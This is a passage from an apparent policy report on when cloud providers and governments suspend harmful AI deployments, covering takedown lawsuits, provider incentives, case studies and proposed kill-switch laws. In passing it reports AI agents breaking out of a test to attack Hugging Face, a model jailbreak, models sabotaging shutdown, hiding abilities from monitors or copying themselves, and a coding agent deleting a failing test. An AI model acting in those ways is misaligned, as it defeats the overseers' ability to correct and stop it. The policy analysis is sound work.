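Microsoft has brought several similar cases since, mostly against sellers of malicious software and phishing kits (tools for making fake login pages). In May 2025 it seized about 2,300 web addresses connected to Lumma, a program that steals passwords. That September it seized 338 addresses belonging to RaccoonO365, which had helped criminals steal at least 5,000 Microsoft logins. In February 2026, Microsoft, Europol and police forces seized 330 addresses in an operation against the phishing service Tycoon 2FA.

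Google used the same procedure against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a network of more than ten million infected devices. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York granted Google a sealed restraining order on 30 May 2025, and then a preliminary injunction, in *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025).

In January 2026, Microsoft worked with police to shut down RedVDS, a kind of cloud provider that rented cheap virtual computers to criminals. The criminals also used generative AI to choose targets and impersonate people. Microsoft attributes about $70 million in reported American fraud losses to activity RedVDS enabled. Seizing its systems cut off many criminals at once, but a similar seizure at an ordinary cloud company would also harm honest customers.

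Some of these cases led to arrests. Police in Nigeria arrested people linked to RaccoonO365 in December 2025, about three months after the seizure. An Egyptian court sentenced members of another phishing group, Fake ONNX, to two to three years in prison in February 2026, 15 months after Microsoft acted against them. Arrests are probably better than seizures at keeping a group from returning, because a new web address is cheap.

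Microsoft prepares for groups to come back. It has put Lumma into a continuing programme intended to stop it from rebuilding, and in some other cases a court-appointed monitor has allowed the company to take down new sites quickly. These programmes address recovery better than a single lawsuit does, but only while somebody keeps looking for new sites. They also mostly concern malware and phishing, so they provide little evidence of how quickly sellers of stolen AI access recover.

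### When the account belongs to a victim

A customer whose key was stolen is a victim, and closing its account would add to the harm. Microsoft therefore replaced the affected customers' credentials in the Storm-2139 case. A provider can do this only once it recognises that someone other than the customer is responsible for the abuse.

Intruders can delete a customer's resources as well as run up a bill. Weizman and Mudi (2026), in *Storm-3168*, describe attackers who entered Azure through compromised service principals, which are identities that customers give to their software. The attackers explored the customers' systems, looked for more credentials and deleted resources. Suspending such a customer's whole account could complete the damage by shutting down the systems the attackers had not deleted.

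In another Microsoft case, two members of Fox Tempest, a group that helped criminals disguise malware as legitimate software, allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft customer accounts themselves. internetcases' *Computer Crime* reports that Microsoft also sued for breach of contract. Microsoft did not make that claim against Storm-2139, presumably because those defendants had used other people's accounts. When an abuser owns the account, the provider can close it and use the lawsuit to pursue the people behind it.

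Seizures can also harm people uninvolved in the abuse. In 2014 Microsoft won control of web addresses belonging to No-IP, a service that criminals used alongside many honest customers. ITPro's *Microsoft calls halt to cybercrime ring takedown following website outages* reported that millions of people suffered outages and that Microsoft appeared to have abandoned the operation within days. Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* (2014) criticised the judge for allowing the seizure without notice to No-IP. Such secrecy stops criminals from hiding evidence, but it also meant that No-IP could not object or warn the court about its honest customers.

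### Why this doesn't work for a legitimate customer's harmful model

Most of Microsoft's claims against Storm-2139 depend on stolen keys or bypassed access controls, so they would not apply to a company that runs a harmful model on an account it pays for. The provider could sue if the customer had broken the contract, but it would not need a judge's permission to use a suspension right already in that contract. It also would not need to seize the customer's website, because it controls the machines and can stop them directly.

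A legitimate customer would also defend itself in court. Anonymous defendants usually lose by default, but even alleged botnet operators sometimes appear. Google sued two named men in 2021, and they persuaded the judge to set aside an early default, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators*. They lost after failing to cooperate with demands for evidence. An AI developer with good lawyers and a plausible explanation could keep a case going much longer, so the provider would have to decide for itself whether to suspend a paying customer.

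## Why providers hesitate to cut off paying customers

When a provider suspends a customer, it immediately loses revenue and angers the customer. If it leaves a harmful system running, the damage may never happen, and if it does, it falls mostly on other people. The provider's decision therefore depends a good deal on who the customer is and how much money is involved.

### What pushes a provider each way

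Providers want to make money and try not to terminate customers, according to Gartner's Lydia Leong. The revenue they would lose varies widely between customers. At $3 an hour per chip, a customer renting eight H100s pays about $17,000 a month. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, or about $109 million a day, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). That total includes a share of OpenAI's own sales as well as payment for computing.

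Customers also pay providers for reliability, and a hospital that sees its host cut off another customer over a disputed complaint may worry that it could be cut off too. A suspended customer can sue or move to a rival. If it moves, the provider loses the business and the harm continues elsewhere.

Keeping a harmful customer also carries risks, because a provider may be liable for harm it knew about and allowed to continue. An attack launched from its machines can lead other networks to block its internet addresses, which hurts its honest customers. Journalists, employees and shareholders may object to what it hosts. Governments are both regulators and large customers, so a provider has reason to stay on good terms with them.

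On a managed model service, withdrawing one model may cost the provider little, because customers can switch to another in the same catalogue. Cutting off the machines a developer rents costs the provider far more.

### Financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

After Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026, Amazon held 14.7% of its shares and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. At the offer price, those stakes were worth about $159 billion and $147 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon's agreement limits it to 12%. The 14.7% and 12% figures probably use different share counts. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, including shares it may still have to issue, and on that basis Amazon has about 10.6%.

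Amazon holds non-voting shares in Anthropic and has no seat on its board, so it can't use its stake to order Anthropic to withdraw a model. Its power over Claude comes from hosting and selling it.

Microsoft owned 24% of OpenAI in September 2026, down from 25% in June. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) notes that OpenAI brought Microsoft more revenue that quarter than either Xbox or search and advertising did. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier business, a debt that would be harder to collect if Microsoft had just cut the company off.

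These developers also account for much of the clouds' order books, the contracted revenue that providers have not yet earned. The September 2026 totals are from 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* for AWS, La Gazette France's *La publicité ralentit chez Google* for Google, and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* for Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports Anthropic's minimum spending from its amended stock-market filing.

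| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding in Anthropic | 14.7% | 13.7% | Bought $1 billion of shares alongside the public offering |
| Holding in OpenAI | Agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion | None reported | 24% |
| Order book | $578 billion | $561 billion | $677 billion, including business software |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $110 billion | $121.3 billion | $44.9 billion |
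| Anthropic's spending as a share of the order book | 19% | 22% | 7% |
| OpenAI's share of the order book | Up to 24% | Not public | 45% in December 2025 |

The 45% comes from an earnings call transcribed in StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, when Microsoft's order book stood at $625 billion. Microsoft's latest release doesn't update that share. The other percentages are the developers' promised spending divided by each provider's order book, and they are approximate because providers may not count every promise in full. OpenAI's 24% share of Amazon's order book assumes that AWS counts all of the $138 billion OpenAI had promised it by February 2026.

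NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic can cancel its $110 billion commitment to Amazon only if Amazon materially breaches the contract, and that Anthropic must make up any shortfall in its spending. A justified suspension might therefore cost Amazon little, since Anthropic would still owe the money, but a wrongful one could count as a breach and release Anthropic from the rest of the commitment. Neither point is clear from the published descriptions of the contract. Sean adds that Anthropic pays only as the clouds deliver capacity, and Anthropic could argue that machines Amazon has switched off don't count as delivered.

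The shareholdings give providers another reason to hesitate. The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* reports that a $16.8 billion paper gain on Anthropic made up about half of Amazon's profit in the first quarter of 2026. If news that AWS had shut down Claude lowered Anthropic's share price by 10%, Amazon's stake would lose about $16 billion, nearly as much as AWS's reported operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter. Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* reports that Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which a long suspension could cause Anthropic to miss.

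A provider's stake in an AI developer can also give it a reason to suspend a harmful deployment, since a disaster involving Claude, for example, would probably hurt Anthropic's shares more than a brief suspension would. But the suspension would lower the share price that day, while the disaster might never happen. Amazon's stake did not stop it from warning the White House about Fable 5, although telling officials about a flaw is a much smaller step than shutting off a partner's machines.

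### A rule for deciding

A simple formula shows how these motives combine. The provider should suspend if

p × L > R + (1 − p) × W

Here p is the probability that the deployment is harmful, L is the provider's own loss if a harmful deployment stays up, R is the revenue it loses by suspending, and W is the extra cost if the suspension turns out to be wrong. Rearranging gives the probability above which the provider should act:

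p > (R + W) / (L + W)

Suppose L is $200 million, R is $20 million and W is $50 million. The threshold is 70/250, or 0.28, so the provider waits until it thinks there is more than a 28% chance that the system is harmful. If it had to count society's whole loss of $2 billion, it would act at about 3%. When its estimate is between 3% and 28%, leaving the system on is best for the provider but puts other people at risk.

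The table varies these invented figures.

| Situation | L | R | W | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider counts only its own loss | $200m | $20m | $50m | 0.28 |
| Provider counts society's loss from the harm | $2,000m | $20m | $50m | 0.03 |
| Provider also counts society's loss from a mistaken suspension | $2,000m | $20m | $500m | 0.21 |
| Provider can stop the harm by suspending one small part | $200m | $1m | $5m | 0.03 |
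| Provider gives up two days of revenue on the scale of OpenAI's | $200m | $217m | $50m | Above 1 |

In the last case, the provider never suspends, even if it is certain of the harm, because the lost revenue exceeds any loss from waiting. The third case shows why 3% should not be taken as the right threshold for society. Other businesses and their users also lose when a provider wrongly shuts down a service they depend on, and including their losses raises the threshold to 21%.

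Being able to suspend just one account or workload lowers a provider's threshold for acting as much as making it bear the whole $2 billion loss would, provided that the narrow suspension stops the harm. Better tools for isolating accounts and workloads could therefore change providers' behaviour without a new law.

The formula treats the decision as a single choice, but a provider can often wait an hour for better evidence or slow the system down in the meantime. It also leaves out the possibility that a government or the public will punish the provider for keeping a customer who turns out to be innocent. If that punishment, G, would cost more than R + W, the provider has a financial reason to suspend a customer it believes to be harmless.

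### WikiLeaks in 2010

WikiLeaks began publishing leaked American diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. After attackers flooded its site with traffic, WikiLeaks moved the site to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. On 30 November the staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about hosting it. Amazon removed the site the next day.

Amazon denied that it had dropped WikiLeaks because of the government's inquiry. It said that WikiLeaks did not own the rights to the documents, as AWS's terms required, and could not have redacted 250,000 of them carefully enough to avoid endangering innocent people. No court had found the publication illegal. WikiLeaks was soon back online, on servers in Sweden.

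The AWS account can't have been worth much to Amazon, so R was close to zero. Free-speech groups criticised the decision, but it did little visible damage to AWS's business. Even modest worry about losing goodwill in Washington would have outweighed the lost revenue and the criticism, whatever Amazon thought of the danger to people named in the cables. Amazon's stated reason and the political one would both have led to the same decision, so it is impossible to tell from the outcome which of them mattered. Still, the case shows that a provider can act within a day when the customer is small and a powerful politician is displeased.

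### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In May the company had said that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

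Microsoft opened a new review with an outside law firm nine days after the report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including that the unit used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data.

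Employees had protested for months against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military, and some had occupied Smith's office in August. Microsoft also risked legal trouble in Europe, where the unit kept the data. These pressures made it harder for Microsoft to do nothing. It limited what it stood to lose by disabling only particular services and continuing its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

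Microsoft's decision took 50 days from the first report. According to the *Guardian*, the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of that report, and intelligence sources said it planned to put the data on AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions about this. Microsoft enforced its own rule against an important government customer, which is more than many critics expected, but much of the material had apparently been moved by then. The case mainly concerned stored recordings rather than a running AI system.

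### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

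Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have military contracts. Taken literally, Hegseth's statement would have required them to stop selling Claude and renting computers to Anthropic, but none did. After the formal designation arrived in early March, Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Defense Department. Google and Amazon also kept Claude available for work unrelated to defence. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a court to pause the designation. Anthropic was still contesting the government's actions in court in June, according to Particle News.

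Amazon dropped WikiLeaks a day after a senator's staff made inquiries, but it kept Anthropic as a customer despite a public threat from the defence secretary. By then Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and many of Amazon's customers relied on Claude. The formal designation was also narrower than the threat, so cloud providers could comply by excluding military work and keep nearly all of the business.

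Money may not be the whole explanation. The government objected to the limits Anthropic placed on Claude, and nobody had accused Claude of attacking anyone. The providers also had a good legal argument that the designation was narrower than Hegseth's statement. They might respond differently to evidence that Claude was causing serious harm. Still, they showed that they will look hard for a way to keep a large developer online and have the legal resources to find one.

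### Liability, safe harbours and duties to act

Making providers pay for harm they could have prevented could change these motives. In the first example above, a law that raised the provider's expected loss from $200 million to $500 million would lower the threshold from 28% to about 13%. The provider would also have a reason to spend more on detecting abuse.

The same law could be very hard on small customers. Suppose an account brings in $20,000 and a wrongful suspension would cost the provider $1 million. With $500 million at risk, the provider should cut the account off if it sees even a 1-in-500 chance of harm, and nearly all the customers it suspended at that level of suspicion would be innocent. Banks have reacted similarly to money-laundering penalties. They have closed the accounts of whole groups, such as charities working in war zones, because checking each customer costs more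 than the business is worth.

Liability can also discourage monitoring, because a provider that is liable only for harm it knew about can save money by not looking for it. A negligence rule avoids part of this problem by making liability depend on whether the provider took reasonable precautions and answered credible complaints. Courts would then have to decide what is reasonable for a company that rents out GPUs and can't read what runs on them.

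A safe harbour would change the other side of the formula by protecting a provider from lawsuits if it suspended a customer in good faith. American banks already have such protection when they report suspicious customers to the government. If a safe harbour reduced W from $50 million to $10 million in the first example, the threshold would fall from 28% to about 14%.

For most customers, a safe harbour would add little, because standard contracts already limit what they can recover. It would matter most for the largest developers. For example, a law could provide that a short suspension based on documented evidence is not a material breach, so that Amazon would not risk a $110 billion contract by pausing some of Anthropic's machines. The protection should apply only if the provider gives reasons and promptly restores service if it was wrong, because otherwise it would also protect careless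 suspensions.

If the law required every provider to suspend harmful deployments, none would lose customers to a more tolerant rival under the same law. The European Union has a similar rule for terrorist content, which hosts must remove within an hour of an order from a national authority. The host does not have to judge the content itself, but the response depends on how quickly officials can assess the evidence. Requiring providers to act without an order would be faster, but they would have to make that judgment themselves.

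Many people object to private companies judging their customers. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks without a hearing, and a government that could not get a court order might privately ask a cloud executive to suspend a customer instead. Cloud providers also have conflicting interests. Anthropic's stock-market filing warns that they could favour their own AI models, Hindustan Times reports. Google could help its Gemini models by suspending Claude, or protect its $147 billion stake in Anthropic by leaving a dangerous version of Claude running.

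Procedures can limit some of this. The Carnegie Endowment points to the Santa Clara Principles, a 2018 set of standards for online platforms that covers transparency, notice and appeal. Applied to AI hosting, they would require the provider to tell the customer what it had found and to have someone other than the original decision-maker hear the appeal. The provider could also publish how often it suspends customers and how often it reverses those suspensions.

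The case for leaving the decision to the provider is strongest when an attack is under way and only the provider can stop it within minutes, and it weakens as the suspension continues. As a reasonable compromise, the provider's safety staff could suspend the deployment for perhaps 24 hours without asking the sales department, but an outside reviewer with no stake in either company would have to approve any extension.

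## Government orders to suspend an AI system

A government can order a suspension when a provider is reluctant to act. Of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, only the EU has a law in force that expressly lets officials take an AI model off the market. Orders under that law go to the model's developer, not to the cloud company that sells it. American officials have used older powers over exports to similar effect, and Congress and the British Parliament have been considering new powers. The table compares the main powers and describes the British bill as ministers introduced it in November 2025.

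| Power | Who receives the order | What triggers it | How fast it binds | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls (in force) | Any company that exports the technology | A security or foreign-policy worry about foreign access | When the company receives the letter | To the Commerce Department, with no automatic pause; little court review | About $375,000 or twice the transaction's value per violation; up to 20 years in prison for deliberate ones |
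| US emergency economic powers (in force) | Anyone under US jurisdiction | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | On the date in the order, often at once | Federal courts | Similar to export controls |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A company that operates a large model and offers it to others | An incident that has already happened | "As soon as practicable" | To the official who gave the order, then a federal court; no automatic pause | Up to $20 million a day |
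| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (proposed) | Regulated companies, including cloud companies and larger data centres | A threat to national security through computer systems | By the date in the direction | Judicial review | £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | The model's developer | The Commission finds the measure "necessary and appropriate" | By the date the Commission sets, usually after a hearing | EU courts; no automatic pause | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

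### What American officials can already do

The Commerce Department can send a company a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting a particular technology. Such a letter took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Commerce could send one to a cloud company as easily as to a developer. The company can appeal within the department but must normally obey in the meantime. American law also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court.

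Export controls only restrict access by foreigners. They don't apply when an American uses a model hosted in Virginia to commit fraud, because nothing has been exported. They also exclude published technology, which generally includes open-weight models.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings with foreign countries and companies after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president could use it to stop an American cloud company from serving a sanctioned customer. The act is poorly suited to suspending an American company's model that serves American users, and it doesn't allow the president to restrict the exchange of information. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to use the act to forbid companies from hosting TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, but federal judges blocked the ban, partly because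 it would have restricted the exchange of information. A developer could make the same argument about a chatbot's answers, but it would be much weaker for an agent that breaks into networks.

Congress later passed a law that, from January 2025, forbade companies to host TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Fines could reach $5,000 per user, or a theoretical $850 billion for the app's 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and TikTok went offline a day later. It returned within about a day, after Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised to delay enforcement. A law aimed at hosts can therefore take a very large service offline, but only while the president wants to enforce it.

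### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; US House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write rules within 90 days that make certain companies keep the ability to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down. DHS would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version, which could keep a hospital's booking system running while the newer model was off.

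The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of the main steps after a "covered incident", as long as the action was proportionate. The company would carry out the order itself. The department would get no direct access to servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
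- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The model hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Under the bill, DHS could act only after an incident had occurred outside structured testing. It therefore couldn't act on a researcher's discovery that a model gives reliable instructions for making a pathogen. The bill wouldn't have covered the Fable 5 jailbreak either, because the jailbreak came from a test and had led to no known attack. Yet Lieu and Moran cited the export restrictions on Fable and Mythos when they announced the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI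 Kill Switch’*.

Under the bill, a company would have to obey a suspension order "as soon as practicable", with no deadline in hours. It would also have to keep the model's weights and telemetry, tell users what to expect where it could, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. A company that petitioned at the end of the 48 hours could therefore wait a week for a decision with its model switched off. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

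Ordinary violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. Even the higher fine might not be enough on its own to make a company comply, because one earning $100 million a day from a model would lose five times as much by obeying the order as by paying the fine. However, the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, and executives who ignored a court order could go to jail.

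### Whether a cloud company selling another firm's model is covered

The sponsors' press release, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the bill as a requirement for developers, but the text on Lieu's website, dated ten days before he introduced the bill, is broader. It applies to a company that operates an AI model or a system containing it, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing used to develop the model must also be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. None of these tests depends on who trained the model, so a cloud company that sells another firm's model can fall under the bill.

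AWS runs Claude on Bedrock and sells access to it, which seems to satisfy the first two tests. Whether it meets the third depends on what counts as its revenue. AWS would need $500 million in Claude sales if everything customers pay counts, but about $3.1 billion if only the cloud company's fee counts, which averaged about 16% of sales in 2025. Microsoft's position is less clear because Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry, but DHS could argue that Foundry is a system containing Claude.

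A company that only rents GPUs to a developer would probably fall outside the definition, since the developer operates the model and offers it to the public. DHS could order Anthropic to shut down Claude, but if Anthropic refused, the bill would give DHS no clear power to make Amazon switch off Anthropic's machines.

The revenue test, read literally, also leaves out new models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned no revenue in 2025. DHS might fix this by treating all Claude models as one system, or by changing the definition, which the bill requires it to update every year. Models that cost less to train could also be left out. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, although the bill might also count the cost of earlier experiments.

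The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out of it, but DHS would still have to show that OpenAI was offering the model to others.

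### Progress in Congress

At least ten more representatives had signed on to H.R. 9917 by 5 October, all but one of them Democrats, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, when unfinished bills expire. He might have a better chance of passing it in the next Congress, since Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

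The Senate has its own bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, from the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy. It would require developers of advanced AI to build in a kill switch, but the companies would decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked for unanimous consent on 16 September, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy rejected that as another delay. A day earlier, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported that senators expected none of their AI bills to advance.

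Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let officials act earlier than H.R. 9917 would. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could act before anyone was hurt, but they would have to predict a catastrophe instead of proving that an incident had happened.

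### The British bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update Britain's security rules for essential services. The government said in a February 2026 committee debate that Part 4 would let the Secretary of State issue national security directions (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). The bill would also put many data centres under the communications regulator, Ofcom, including medium and large ones that house other companies' machines. A minister could perhaps direct one of these data centres to disconnect a dangerous AI system, but the bill as introduced didn't expressly provide for this.

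Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add an express power to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". His new clause, which the campaign group ControlAI published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have let ministers give themselves these "last-resort powers" only through later regulations. Those regulations would have had to set out who received the order and how to appeal. In a colocation data centre, such an order would usually mean cutting the power or the network.

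Members of the House of Lords were still asking for emergency shutdown powers in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*), so the Commons appears to have passed the bill without Sobel's clause. Two of those peers, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill regulates, according to a UK Parliament amendment paper. That change would have given AI companies security duties, but it would not have given anyone the power to close a data centre.

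The government has resisted some attempts to widen the bill. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government rejected a proposal for a single cyber regulator while proposing 64 amendments of its own. On 19 October it added an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is intended to help establish how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with a consultation and further regulations to follow.

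Smith (2026), a critic, thinks the clause goes much further. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, she writes that officials could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. A developer could fall under the bill if a British energy company or data centre used its model. Neither account describes a power to order a shutdown. By late October the bill had reached its last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine such a broad clause.

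### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act calls this a request, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers that refuse. It does not appear to have had a model withdrawn yet.

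The developer usually gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, though the Commission can shorten this period in urgent cases. The Commission can also hold talks first and accept binding commitments instead of issuing an order. This process suits a persistent fault in a model better than an attack in progress. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts but must comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the decision.

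The Commission can't send an Article 93 request to a cloud company that only offers another firm's model. Requests go to the model's "provider", which in the act means the company that developed the model, or had it developed, and put it on the market under its own name. Amazon is the provider of its own Nova models but not of Claude. If the Commission wanted Claude withdrawn, it would write to Anthropic, which would have to tell Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop selling it in the EU.

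This chain fails for open-weight models, because many open licences let a cloud company that already has a copy keep running it even if the developer stops distributing the weights. National authorities have a separate power over AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as chatbots. They can order distributors and business users, as well as developers, to fix or withdraw a dangerous system within at most 15 working days. A cloud company that sells a chatbot could receive such an order, but one that sells only access to a bare model might argue that it supplies a component rather than a system.

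### Supporters and critics of shutdown powers

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls H.R. 9917 a "commonsense safeguard" and argues that no company should deploy advanced AI without a reliable off switch. Lieu adds that the government needs clear authority and a clear process. The removal of Fable 5 supports his point, because officials relied on an export law. H.R. 9917 would at least define the incidents that justify an order, provide an appeal and require a report to Congress.

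Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyberattack (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic makes this worry reasonable. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary would both decide whether an incident had occurred and hear the first appeal. But if the bill were rejected, the government would still have its export powers, which are subject to even less review. Requiring a judge to approve any order lasting longer than a day or two would be a better protection.

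The bill's trigger for loss-of-control scenarios is too vague. It requires only that a model pursue a goal nobody intended, even if no harm results, because the death and damage thresholds apply only to a different kind of incident. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program arguably qualifies, and such things happen often. The requirement of proportionate action should prevent a shutdown over a deleted test, but a company would have to rely on the Secretary's judgement. Requiring serious harm, or a credible risk of it, would narrow the power without making it useless.

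Thierer also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the rule requires and stop there. H.R. 9917 partly supports this criticism, because it provides for inspections after an order but doesn't expressly require a company to test its switch beforehand. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the possibility that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch. This is a good reason to put the controls outside the model's reach and to practise using them. Even an imperfect switch would be worth having, since it would still stop many models that don't resist.

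### When the companies are in different countries

Suppose a Chinese developer's open-weight model runs in a French data centre owned by an American cloud company, and a customer's agent uses it to attack a British hospital. Britain has the strongest reason to act, but the machines and both companies' headquarters are outside its territory. It could put pressure on the cloud company's British subsidiary. French authorities could enter the data centre with a court order. If American officials had a suitable legal power, they could order the parent company to act, and its engineers could stop the machines remotely from the United States. China could order the developer to act, but the developer has no control over copies that other people run.

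The cloud company's home country and the country with the data centre are usually best placed to stop an AI system. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, already requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. It covers evidence rather than suspensions, but it also treats the company's control as more important than the machine's location. H.R. 9917, a US House bill, would allow the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to investigate abroad where the law permits. If a foreign developer had no American staff or assets, DHS could fine it but would struggle to collect.

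European customers may see an American order to stop servers in Frankfurt as a threat, particularly if a hospital or ministry depends on them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised in April 2025 that the company would challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The promise might protect Europeans from a politically motivated order, but it could also delay a justified one. It covers only contesting the order. If Microsoft lost in an American court, it would have to comply or break American law.

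Two governments can also give a company conflicting orders. The EU already forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran, and it could pass a similar rule for AI services. A company may be able to obey both governments by suspending the model only for users in one country. This works for a chatbot whose harm is local, but not for an agent that attacks computers abroad, because the agent can harm the same victims wherever its user lives.

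Likewise, an EU withdrawal removes a model only from the European market. The model could stay available in Brazil, and a European might still reach it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Britain has less leverage because it depends heavily on foreign models and clouds. Smith cites research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. She fears that more regulation would make this worse.

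Police forces in several countries can coordinate a seizure when they have months to prepare, as they did against the phishing service Tycoon 2FA. No treaty appears to let one government have an AI system in another country suspended within hours. In an emergency, British officials would probably do best to phone the American cloud company hosting the system, send it the evidence and ask it to suspend the customer under their contract.

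## Moving a deployment to another provider after a cut-off

A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access only to its own machines, so the customer may be able to restart elsewhere. The social network Parler came back online with a smaller host after about five weeks, and a small AI service could be running again within hours. How quickly a customer can restart depends mostly on whether it has the model's weights and how many GPUs it needs.

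### What a restart requires

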